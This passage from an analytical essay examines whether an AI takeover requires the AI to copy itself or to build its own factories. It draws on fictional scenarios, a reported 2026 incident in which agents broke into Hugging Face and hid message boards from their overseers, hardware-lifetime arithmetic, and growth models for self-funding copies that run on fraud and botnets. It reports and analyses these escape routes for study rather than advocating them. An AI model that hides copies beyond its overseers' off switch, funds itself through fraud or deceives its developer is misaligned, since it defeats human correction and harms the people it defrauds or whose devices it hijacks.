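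If such a coup succeeds, people are in control, not an AI, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that an AI must copy itself to take control, though it is close to one. If the AI were secretly serving its own goals instead of a general's, it would still have replaced the soldiers and officials, and the same coup would be an AI takeover that required only the positions people had given the AI.

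Finally, an AI could use a replicator other than itself. A pathogen spreads without further help once released, so a system confined to one data centre might use one to kill people everywhere or to threaten them into obedience. This would refute the claim that the AI must replicate, but not the broader claim that something must. The plan has serious problems. The system would need people or machines to do its laboratory work, and no known pathogen could kill all humans. A threat could work without killing everyone, but making it would reveal which system people need to switch off, and a system with no copies elsewhere would be especially vulnerable to that.

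### Two written scenarios

The most detailed accounts of AI takeover are stories written by people who think something like them could happen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it develops models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and has two endings, "race" and "slowdown".

Early in the plot, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Agent-2 never does this, though Chinese spies copy it by stealing its weights.

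Agent-4, the system that eventually causes the trouble, stays at OpenBrain, which runs hundreds of thousands of instances of it and relies on it for research. The scenario is explicit that Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because it will receive more responsibility as long as it seems loyal. Agent-4 works on its successor, Agent-5, and shapes the new system to serve Agent-4's goals. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on despite warnings, the government comes to trust Agent-5, and AI systems later kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

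Agent-5 could be called Agent-4's offspring because it carries on Agent-4's goals, but it is a new model rather than a working copy. Building it without human approval would cross the Beijing red line, though in the story OpenBrain wants it built. The AI therefore takes over without copying itself out of the company.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story, in which a model called Sable does copy itself. It gets hold of its own weights and runs on computers that its developer doesn't know about, where it can plan unobserved and the developer can't retire it. It later arranges the release of an engineered virus, and people turn to AI for help with the disease.

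Sable's escape matters to the story because much of what follows happens out of its developer's sight, but it matters less to the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one way things could go, and say the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. If Sable's developer had trusted it as OpenBrain trusts Agent-4, Sable could have done much of its planning while still working for the developer.

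The two scenarios differ on copying largely because they differ on how much the developer hands over to the AI. Neither is evidence that events would go this way, since a writer can choose what the humans notice and when, and can skip a step that would fail in practice. But if an AI must copy itself to take control, some step in the race ending has to be impossible without copying. The obvious candidate is the step at which OpenBrain could still have shut the AI down.

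### The off switch

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recalls that in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned (has goals its developer did not intend) and shuts it down. Anyone who thinks copying is necessary can cite this case, because every route to control that stays inside human institutions depends on humans not using an off switch they still have. If the AI had copies elsewhere, that switch would no longer be enough to stop it. Air and colleagues write that once agents have left the system they were launched on and begun to replicate, there is "no single off switch", and people have to find and disable every copy.

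OpenAI had such a switch in 2026. On 20 July, the company linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents and began shutting down the tests. By 23 July it had reportedly stopped all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. If the weights had been running on other people's servers, OpenAI could not have stopped them by acting only on its own machines.

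However, the company was slow to shut the agents down. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff on call looked into suspicious activity and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July the company took the affected software store offline, which happened to wipe the message board, and two days later it resumed its hacking tests. Agents had a new board running by 8 July. About eight weeks passed between the first signs and the shutdown, and in that time the agents' only protection was that the people who could have stopped them didn't understand what was going on.

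Running more copies lets an AI do more work, but it only helps the AI survive if the copies can't all be stopped together. Suppose that defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and disabling any given copy, and that each copy is in a different place and has an independent chance of survival. If there are 100 copies, the defenders' chance of disabling all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. This overstates the copies' chance of survival, since whatever reveals one may reveal others. An AI with 300,000 instances in one company's data centres can do the work of 300,000 copies, but those instances count as only one copy for survival because a single decision can stop them all.

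The developer can therefore supply labour on a huge scale, but it can also switch the AI off. An AI that stays on the developer's systems has to last until people are too dependent on it to do that. If there were a 10 per cent chance each month that someone would notice and act, the AI would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting two years. If the monthly chance were 1 per cent, it would have about a 79 per cent chance. Nobody knows the real monthly figure, which depends on how well the AI conceals itself and how hard the company looks. But in the cases that favour the AI, its chance of lasting isn't zero, and self-copying would be strictly necessary only if an AI that stayed on the developer's systems failed every time.

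Leaving also has disadvantages for an AI. A developer that discovers an escaped copy will monitor its remaining copies much more closely. The escaped copy also loses the hardware it was running on, and Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. A bigger problem for the copy is that the company keeps training better models. An agent still inside the company might recruit those models or influence their training, while one hiding on hijacked servers would fall steadily behind them. This is why Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that she considers rogue deployments inside companies the most likely to grow into a takeover.

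She also mentions that agents that can't take their own weights out could get some of both by setting up open-weight models elsewhere and instructing them to help. This would resemble the Palisade tests in which Claude installed Qwen. The agents would have helpers beyond the developer's reach without having copied themselves.

People can also remove the developer's ability to shut an AI down. A company does this whenever it publishes a model's weights, and thieves could do it by stealing weights the company meant to keep private. Copies would then be on many machines in different countries, even though the AI did nothing to put them there. Each owner could still turn off their own machine, so this is not quite the situation premise 2 describes, but an AI with many willing or careless owners may not need anything more.

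So premise 2 is false as it stands, and so is the claim that copying is necessary. The reply about the off switch supports the weaker claim that an AI able to place copies out of reach has a better chance of taking control than an equally skilled AI that can't. This advantage would matter most when people have noticed a problem and can still do something about it. An AI that nobody suspects gains little from outside copies and risks being caught making them.

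### Replication in company safety policies

AI companies used to give self-replication more weight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company must have in place before its models reach certain levels of ability. In early versions, signs that a model could replicate autonomously were one trigger for a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3.

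Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced this trigger with what it called a checkpoint. A model would reach it if it could do a range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and speed up its preparations, but would not automatically have to apply the stricter safeguards. The policy treated this level of autonomy as a stage on the way to more dangerous abilities, and set a separate, binding threshold for models that could automate AI research. Air and colleagues report that version 3.0 then dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

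OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went through a similar change. The first version, from December 2023, assigned the highest risk level for autonomy to a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human direction. The second version, from April 2025, splits up the autonomy category. AI self-improvement remains a tracked category, so a model's level in it can delay release. Autonomous replication and adaptation is now a research category, so a model's ability to replicate can't delay its release.

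OpenAI's stated reason is that research categories could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its conditions for tracking. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing technology allows, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. This reason concerns how well the company can specify and test the danger. Neither it nor Anthropic's move to a checkpoint shows whether an AI would need to replicate to take control. The changes fit the view that replication is one contributor among several, but a company might also make them because a threshold is hard to measure or because its models are about to cross it.

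Measured success at replication tasks was rising fast in those years, so it would have been an odd time for the companies to decide that the ability no longer deserved attention. UK AISI still tests for it as a possible precursor to AI systems escaping human control. There is a better case for giving priority to automated research, because a model that does a company's research gains influence over its successors, which is the most important step both in Cotra's account and in *AI 2027*.

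A strict replication threshold would probably not have prevented the events of July 2026, because the agents did their damage without copying themselves. Monitoring the agents might have prevented it. OpenAI normally used other models to check the reasoning of many of its agents for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not done so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also tightened access to model weights.

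## Whether an AI must build its own machines to keep control

An AI that seized control without building anything would still run on processors that people made, in buildings that people look after. The argument that lasting control requires construction starts from wear and tear:

1. An AI's hardware wears out, so the AI needs a supply of replacements.
2. People who are dead, or who refuse to work for the AI, will not make them.
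3. So an AI that outlives human cooperation must control machines that can make replacements.

The conclusion applies only to an AI that has lost its human workers. How long such an AI could last without them depends on how fast its hardware fails.

### How long the hardware would last

Suppose that a fixed share f of working processors fails each year and nobody makes new ones. After t years the share still working is (1 − f)^t, and half remain after

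t = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − f).

If f is 9 per cent, half remain after about 7.3 years and 15 per cent after 20 years.

The 9 per cent figure comes from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. Over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training about 220 times, a rate of 9 per cent a year. Some of those processors probably worked again after a restart, and training is hard on hardware, so the rate of permanent failure may be lower. At 3 per cent a year, half the processors would still work after 23 years. But the formula assumes that an old processor is no more likely to fail than a new one, which becomes less true as solder joints and other parts age.

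An AI could make its processors last longer by running fewer at a time. If it ran one in ten and kept the rest switched off as spares, the spares would last a century at a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, as long as they kept well in storage. The AI would get much less work done, but without rivals it might not need to do much.

Power and cooling would fail far sooner without maintenance. Most power grids would probably shut down within days or weeks if their staff left, because someone has to balance supply and demand, repair lines and deliver fuel. A data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for a few days at most. Racks of AI processors can overheat within minutes once the cooling stops.

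Repair robots could prevent some of these failures, but the remaining losses would compound, since a processor needs both power and cooling. Suppose that each year 9 per cent of processors fail and, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of sites permanently lose power and another 5 per cent lose cooling. The share still running is then multiplied each year by 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.82, and half the processors are out of action after three and a half years.

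An AI without human help would therefore need machines almost immediately to maintain its hardware, and within years or decades it would also need machines to make new hardware.

### A machine that builds itself

People have often doubted that a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, collects several of their arguments. One is that an assembly line can make cars, but no number of cars could build an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. If the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of itself, and so on without end.

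John von Neumann had answered both objections in lectures of December 1949, which appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He wrote φ(X) for a description of a machine X, coded on a tape, and divided the work among three devices:

- A constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- A copier, B, turns any tape into two identical tapes.
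- A controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.

To replicate, the machine A + B + C starts with a tape that describes it, φ(A + B + C). C first makes B turn this tape into two. C then makes A build a new A + B + C from one tape, which A uses up. Finally, C attaches the other tape to the new machine and separates them from the old one. The new machine has everything the old one started with, so it can replicate too. The old machine has no tape left, but if B makes three tapes at the start, both machines end up with one.

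The regress never begins, because the tape describes only A + B + C and not itself. A follows the tape as instructions for building the new machine, and B copies the marks without interpreting them, which gives the new machine its own tape. If B never copied the tape, the new machine would have no description and could not replicate, and if A never read it, the process would produce more tapes but no machine.

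The design isn't circular either, because von Neumann could specify A, B and C for any X and only then choose A + B + C as the X to build.

He also considered a machine that would examine itself directly instead of using a tape. But probing a working machine may set off its parts and change what is being recorded, whereas a tape stays still while B reads it. Living cells use DNA in the same way as the tape. They read it to make proteins and copy it when they divide, though nobody knew its structure in 1949.

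If the tape also describes another device, D, the machine produces a D each time it replicates. For an AI, D could be a batch of processors, so a factory would copy itself and also make the computers the AI runs on. An agent that copies its weights onto an existing server does only the copier's job, because people have already done the constructor's job by making the server.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that von Neumann's design isn't the simplest way for something to replicate. He wanted his machine's descendants to be able to evolve, so he gave it a constructor that could build anything describable in terms of its stock of parts. An AI's factory would need to build only its own kind of machinery and the AI's hardware.

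### Closure

Von Neumann imagined his machine floating among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and he put off the question of fuel. His argument removes the logical objection to self-building machines but leaves open where the parts would come from. Replication becomes trivial if the surroundings supply enough of what the machine needs. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

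Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating machine can supply. In the summer of 1980, a team in the NASA study tried to design a lunar factory with complete closure. It would arrive as a 100-ton seed and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Under a roof of solar cells, the factory would extract chemical elements from lunar soil dug up by robots, make parts and assemble them. In a working year it would produce another 100 tons of its own components. The team chose the 100 tons and the one year as trial values and called its numbers crude estimates.

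According to the team's growth table, such factories could be making 3.7 billion tons a year after 18 working years, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. This figure assumes that every existing unit helps to build the next one, so the nth unit takes only 1/n of a year and the number of units grows about 2.7-fold each year. If each unit builds only its own copy, the number doubles each year, and annual output after 18 years is 13 million tons, about 1/280 as much.

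To achieve closure, a designer lists every part that the factory can't make and adds machines to make those parts. The added machines contain parts too, some of which the factory can't make either. If each part on the list leads to m further parts on average, a factory that starts with N kinds of part ends up with

N(1 + m + m² + …) = N/(1 − m).

When m is 0.5, the list doubles, and when m is 0.9, it grows tenfold. When m is 1 or more, the list never ends, so closure is impossible. Freitas and Gilbreath argue that m must be below 1 for human industry as a whole, because it already makes all the machines it uses. They did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

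Earlier studies of non-replicating factories in space had found closure of 90 to 96 per cent attainable. The engineers called the remaining parts "vitamin parts". These would be light but hard-to-make items, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which a factory on the Moon could import from Earth.

A percentage of this kind is misleading for an AI trying to do without people. A factory that made everything except its computer chips might have closure of over 99 per cent by weight, but it would stop replicating when the chips ran out, and whoever supplied the chips could stop it sooner by withholding them. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore treats nearly complete closure as the most critical requirement, which means making every component and every tool needed to make them.

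The best-known attempt at a machine that makes its own parts is RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005. It can print roughly half the parts for another printer in plastic, not counting nuts and bolts. People buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the machine. There were an estimated 4,500 RepRap machines after two and a half years. If they all descended from one printer, their number doubled about every ten weeks. A machine that makes only some of its own parts can still multiply quickly as long as people want more of it.

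### The hardest parts to make

Advanced chips would probably be the hardest thing for an AI to make without human workers. TSMC makes most of the world's leading processors in Taiwan. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, including mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. A new chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars and takes years to build. An AI would have to replace the workers at every stage of this supply chain, and some of what they know has never been written down.

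An AI could settle for older chip designs, which many more factories can make and which do not need ASML's most advanced machines. These chips would use more electricity for the same work, and a model might run far more slowly on them, but in the long run being able to replace its chips would help an AI more than speed would.

An AI that took over the Earth would also start from a much better position than the NASA team's seed on the Moon, because it would inherit mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories that already work together. It would not have to design a small factory with complete closure, because the existing economy has closure as a whole. The missing component is labour, including the technicians who replace worn pumps or find out why a machine has stopped.

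### Using people as the missing part

People might supply that labour. An AI could pay the staff of chip factories if it controlled money, persuade them if people trusted it, or force them if it controlled weapons or food. Human rulers have held power for decades in these ways without being able to make their own weapons. So an AI would need to build its own machines only if people were gone or refused to work.

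But a takeover is complete only when people cannot reverse it. If power workers and chip engineers could shut the AI down by refusing to work, it would not have fully taken over. In theory, these workers would have strong leverage, because the AI's processors would last for years but its electricity would run out within a few days.

A strike of this kind would also cut off the strikers' own water, food and hospitals. They would have to organise it while the AI could read their messages, and each of them would have a reason to let others take the risk. The AI could stock enough fuel and spare parts to outlast a short strike, and a few thousand willing workers might be enough to keep some data centres running. Whether people could refuse therefore depends on politics as much as engineering. If they couldn't, an AI could stay in control without building any machines of its own, for as long as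 people kept maintaining it.

An AI that depended on people and understood its situation would have a reason to keep them alive until it had robots to replace them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems build a large robot economy before they kill almost everyone. This dependence offers humanity only limited protection, because an AI could kill people after misjudging how well it would manage alone, or in pursuit of a goal that did not require it to last.

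### The industrial explosion

If AI could also do the physical work of factories, industry would no longer need people and could grow much faster than it does now. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe how this growth might come in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Finally, much smaller machines, possibly nanotechnology, replicate faster still. The essay assumes plentiful AI labour that matches the most capable people but does not surpass them.

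They estimate the speed of the robot stage in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the essay prints both figures as billions). If all that output were buildings and equipment, manufacturing would double its stock in about two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of making another one. Simple arithmetic gives five months. They raise this to between one and two years to account for complications such as the need for new factories, then lower it to about a year because AI would take over the thinking that companies now pay people to do. They still expect the first real-world doublings to take a few years each.

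After that, growth would speed up, because producers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the time per doubling halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the first 30 take about six years.

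They think the Earth could support roughly a billionfold increase in the number of robots, which would take about thirty doublings. They assume the robots could use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet and would need 100 watts each, which is enough for 10^14 robots, or about 12,500 for every living person. They suggest that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks.

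Their own extrapolation shows why that last part is doubtful. When they continue the learning trends up to 10^14 robots, the cautious version gives doubling times of a few days and the boldest gives less than a second, which is absurd for a machine that has to mine ore. The trends must stop at some unknown point.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting speed from more detailed data. He assumes AI that can do any human work at a competitive cost, which he says current systems are not close to. He uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. He then applies von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow when it puts its output back into production. He finds that physical output would double about once a year with no human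 labour and no new technology, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest one of their two methods. Both analyses also assume that the hardest problem, building AI that can do nearly everything a human worker can, has already been solved.

### Objections to the fast estimates

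*The industrial explosion* assumes that the economy reinvests all of its output. In the discussion below it, one of its authors concedes this and adds that the real economy reinvests only about 20 per cent, and that doublings at this rate would take five times as long.

Wear and tear makes the effect larger than that. If p is a year's output divided by the value of the equipment, s is the share of output that goes into new equipment, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, then the equipment grows at a rate of

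g = sp − d.

The manufacturing figures give a p of about 0.48. If d is 9 per cent, full reinvestment doubles the equipment in 1.8 years, and reinvesting half doubles it in 4.6 years. Reinvesting 20 per cent barely replaces what wears out, so doubling takes more than a century. These estimates are rough, partly because d is a single failure rate for everything from lathes to roofs. Using finer data, Binder gets a doubling every 20 months when half of output goes back into production, but he notes that most investment today only replaces worn-out equipment.

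By the same formula, an AI could hold its equipment steady by reinvesting d/p, or about 19 per cent of output. An AI that already ruled would need closure and a workforce to keep control, but not explosive growth. Rapid growth matters more to an AI, or a country, that is still competing with others. Binder expects such competition to push reinvestment up, and he points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

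Robots may be unable to do some tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This answers the objection if people cooperate, but not for an AI that has lost its human workers, because its production would stop if robots couldn't do even one essential task.

Critics in the discussion argue both that replication could be faster and that it could be slower. One thinks animals are a poor guide to the limit, since a superintelligent AI could probably design something better than evolution has. Another suggests engineered insects that would multiply and then merge into larger biological robots. A thousand one-milligram flies that doubled every two days would weigh as much as ten billion 100-kilogram robots after 100 days. One of the essay's authors replies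 that metamorphosis changes a single animal and does not join millions together, and that larger and more complex animals breed more slowly. Another commenter doubts that AI short of superintelligence could design such creatures.

### What robots can do in 2026

More than four million industrial robots work in factories, but most of them repeat preprogrammed movements. Robots have helped to make robots for decades. At a plant owned by the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc, they reportedly do so unsupervised for weeks at a time, using materials and components from outside suppliers.

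Newer robots are more adaptable. Binder reports that AI systems with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He argues that controlling robots has long been the main obstacle, because mechanical arms operated remotely by people have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and later performed surgery. Figure, an American company, announced in late 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant, though this was a single task in a place that people had prepared for it.

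The NASA team proposed four steps towards a self-replicating factory. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, it would also make other products. In the third, it would make its own parts from bars and sheets of metal, and in the fourth, it would start from ore and soil. Today's factories automate some of the work in each step, but no known group of robots can complete even the third without people, since they would have to make their own motors and chips.

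Robots are also still scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts 2025 humanoid production at about 16,000, with output doubling every six months. Most components would not limit production, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow and exact movement, currently limits it to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. At that pace, output would reach the limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit.

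Even 500,000 humanoid robots a year would be few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who work in manufacturing. An AI would not have to replace all of them, because it would have no use for most consumer goods. It would need enough robots to operate the mines, power stations, chip factories and repair shops that keep its own hardware running, and nobody has worked out how many that is.

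## Whether a population of copies would be enough

An AI could take control without copying itself, but copying might still be all it needs. A model that spread faster than people could remove it might eventually have enough machines, money and labour to overpower humanity. The Slammer worm shows that spreading quickly isn't enough for a program that can't plan. Copies of a capable model are a harder case because they can earn money, look for new ways into computers and divide up work.

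### From loose weights to damage

METR, the non-profit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, set out a scenario of this kind in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). It begins when a developer publishes a model's weights, a thief steals them, or the model copies itself out. The copies obtain money and buy computing power to run more copies. The population grows until it can do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It evades attempts to shut it down and then does large-scale damage.

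METR considered whether agents could earn income from business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and tricks a company into sending money. It estimated that agents that captured 5 per cent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. American victims reported losses of about $2.9 billion in 2023, and 5 per cent of that is $145 million, so the estimate seems to include foreign victims or unreported losses.

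An agent has no legal identity, which makes it harder to rent or buy processors. METR thought that shell companies would get the agents past basic identity checks. The agents could also buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then used for inference. To avoid shutdown, they could spread their processors over many sites. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that the agents could probably hide most of these sites if they competently used existing methods of staying anonymous.

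METR found no decisive barrier in the steps it examined, but this doesn't show that the scenario is likely. For example, someone would still have to collect a graphics card from a shop and plug it in.

Reaching the upper end of the population range would also take far more money than the fraud would bring in. $200 million a year would rent about 11,000 data-centre processors at $50 a day each. One processor can serve several agents at once, so this might support tens of thousands of agents, but hardly the equivalent of millions of workers.

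METR still gave the threat lower priority than others, because it was unclear how much replication would add to the harm that such capable models could do anyway. Criminals could use the same models, for instance, without any model escaping. UK AISI's RepliBench does not cover the last step in METR's scenario, so passing every task would not show how much damage a model could do.

The Palisade and Toronto experiments have since shown other ways to complete the early steps. They used models whose weights were already public, so no developer had to lose control of them, and their agents took over processors instead of renting them. There is much less evidence about earning money and hiding from investigators, because the experiments simulated these steps or left them out.

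### Copies that pay their own way

Suppose, for illustration, that a copy costs $50 a day to run and earns $60, and that starting another copy costs $100. Ten copies make a profit of $100 a day, enough to start one new copy, so the population grows by 10 per cent a day and doubles in about a week. If defenders shut down 5 per cent of the copies each day, the population takes about two weeks to double, and if they shut down 10 per cent, it stops growing.

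More generally, if w is a copy's daily income, c its daily running cost, k the cost of starting another copy and x the share shut down each day, the daily growth rate is

g = (w − c)/k − x.

Growth depends on the gap between income and cost, so a small fall in income can slow it a lot. If each copy earned $55 instead of $60, growth before shutdowns would halve. If each earned less than $50, it could not cover its own costs.

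Each copy's income would probably fall as the population grew. If all the copies shared a market worth $200 million a year, or about $550,000 a day, it could support at most 11,000 copies that each needed $50 a day. If 5 per cent were shut down each day, each copy would need to earn $55 a day to replace the losses, and the market would still support about 10,000. But if no copy could earn more than $60 a day and shutdowns rose above 10 per cent a day, the population would die out. Defenders who removed copies slightly too slowly could therefore see little effect, even though removing them a little faster would eliminate the population.

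Escaped copies might not earn enough from honest work. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents will be competitive at tasks they can do, because they can work for much less than people. But they would increasingly compete with agents run by companies, which buy computing power in bulk and don't have to hide. Competition between those companies would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the models, leaving an escaped copy little or no profit. It would do better in areas where legitimate companies don't compete, such as fraud, though human criminals could use the same models for that.

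The copies could instead steal their computing power, which would bring c close to zero. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes two further possibilities that Anthropic raised, in which a worm sells its services through a freelancing website or steals people's login details and uses their accounts with commercial AI providers.

Hijacked devices can earn money even without AI. The Kimwolf botnet turned infected Android television boxes into a network that carries other people's internet traffic, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that its operators also installed software to sell the boxes' bandwidth. A replicator on stolen hardware could make money the same way. Its growth would then depend mainly on how many suitable machines it could capture and hold.

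### How much thinking two million boxes could do

Kimwolf took over more than two million unofficial Android television devices, according to a count by the security firm Synthient, reported by CyberScoop. If it took fifteen devices to run each copy of a 26-billion-parameter model, as in Anthropic's experiment, two million could run about 133,000 copies.

At the measured 0.39 tokens a second per group, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, gives 80,000 and compares this to the output of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. That total would require 0.6 tokens a second from each group, about 50% more than the experiment measured. Centrum.cz also gives 40 processors, but as an upper limit. At the same ratio of tokens to processors, 52,000 tokens a second would match 26 processors.

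The fifteen boxes in the experiment shared a local network, whereas most of Kimwolf's would be in different homes. If passing results between boxes added a twentieth of a second at each of fifteen steps, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, and the total would fall to about 40,000 tokens a second. On the other hand, a group could raise the total by working on several texts at once, since fourteen boxes otherwise wait while one calculates. The real total could therefore be higher or lower, but the estimate would have to be too low by a very large factor for Kimwolf to compete with an AI company.

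In October 2025 the AI start-up Poolside announced plans for a first cluster of 40,000 GB300 processors, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Kimwolf's two million television boxes might equal 40 H100s, a thousandth of that number, and a GB300 is considerably faster than an H100. Data-centre servers commonly hold eight H100s, so a replicator would gain as much computing power from capturing five such servers as from capturing all the boxes. The boxes would be more useful to it as a place to survive than as a source of computing power.

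Each copy would also be very slow. At 0.39 tokens a second, it would write about 34,000 tokens a day, so a job that takes 500,000 tokens would last 15 days. More copies could do more such jobs at once, but each job would still take 15 days unless the copies could divide it up.

Having many copies helps most when only one needs to succeed. If each copy had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way into some valuable system, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 133,000 copies succeeded would be 74 per cent. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower. If the model cannot do the task at all, more copies do not help.

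### Agents that copy only their text files

An agent that rents its model does not need to capture powerful hardware. It copies only a few small text files, and *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that uploading them takes about a second. Starting a copy would also be cheap. If it cost $5, again purely for illustration, and each agent had a surplus of $1 a day, the population could grow by 20 per cent a day.

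Free hosting accounts might be enough for the first copies, and some users have already given an agent a card number or left a browser logged in to a payment service. The essay suggests that copies could then raise money through gig work, prediction markets, new cryptocurrency tokens, scams and requests for donations. Many of agents' attempts to fund themselves have failed, and it is hard to tell how many of the reported successes are real.

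People might not notice such an agent, because from outside it looks like any other web program that calls a language model. Once they notice it, they can cut off its hosting, money or model. They can also exploit security flaws in the harness, which would affect every agent running the same version until someone fixes the flaws.

These measures could fail, for example if an agent issued new cryptocurrency tokens faster than anyone could block the old ones. A project called Moltbunker claims to let agents run copies of themselves on a network without central gatekeepers. The essay suggests that the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version could appear within a year or so.

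The likely harms are fraud, phishing, spam and wasted computing power, which criminals already cause. Text files do not make an agent more capable than the model it rents, and the providers of the strongest models could cut off the agent's access.

### The dispute over a persistent botnet

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year or sooner AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*. The television-box study followed in October. The evidence that such a botnet would last is much better than the evidence that it could spread that far.

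Botnets already last a long time without AI. Krebs on Security (January 2026) reported that the Kimwolf botnet was still on millions of devices, although some of the companies whose networks it had exploited had taken steps to block it. The security firm Infoblox found that nearly a quarter of its customers' networks had contacted a Kimwolf-related address since October 2025. According to Hive Security, the botnet lost 600,000 devices but was back to two million within days, though this is weaker evidence than the other reports. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, which was spreading again within a year after authorities from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021.

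These botnets had human operators who could repair them, but a capable agent might make those repairs itself. There would also be no operator to arrest and, as Zhou and Freeman point out, no central point to switch off.

Hijacking the entire internet would take far more. The world has well over ten billion connected devices. Kimwolf's two million were less than 0.02 per cent of them and among the easiest to break into. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

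Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the study as an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also reports that other sceptics think AI models are too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models and the study concerns open-weight ones. Its claims therefore deserve careful checking, but Anthropic itself disclosed the study's main weaknesses, including the open debugging interface.

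Two academics quoted by Geo News were more concerned. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after that summer's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction.

Some people in AI safety have long argued that their field neglects autonomous replication. They fear that the spread would become irreversible once a publicly available model can earn enough to pay its own running costs and adapt well enough to hide. Anyone could still download the original weights, and a single surviving copy could start the spread again. Governments could not simply turn off the internet, because food deliveries depend on it.

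Others in the field reply that escaped copies would have to keep avoiding removal while falling behind the models that companies train. Millions of AI systems doing sensitive work with human approval would have a much shorter route to power.

The comparison of computing power supports this reply, but copies would not necessarily keep falling further behind. They could download each new open-weight model as it came out, keeping their notes and instructions while replacing the model that carries them out. They would then stay roughly as far behind the leading companies as open-weight models are, if their hardware could run the new models. That condition would seriously restrict a population running on television boxes.

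### What defenders can do

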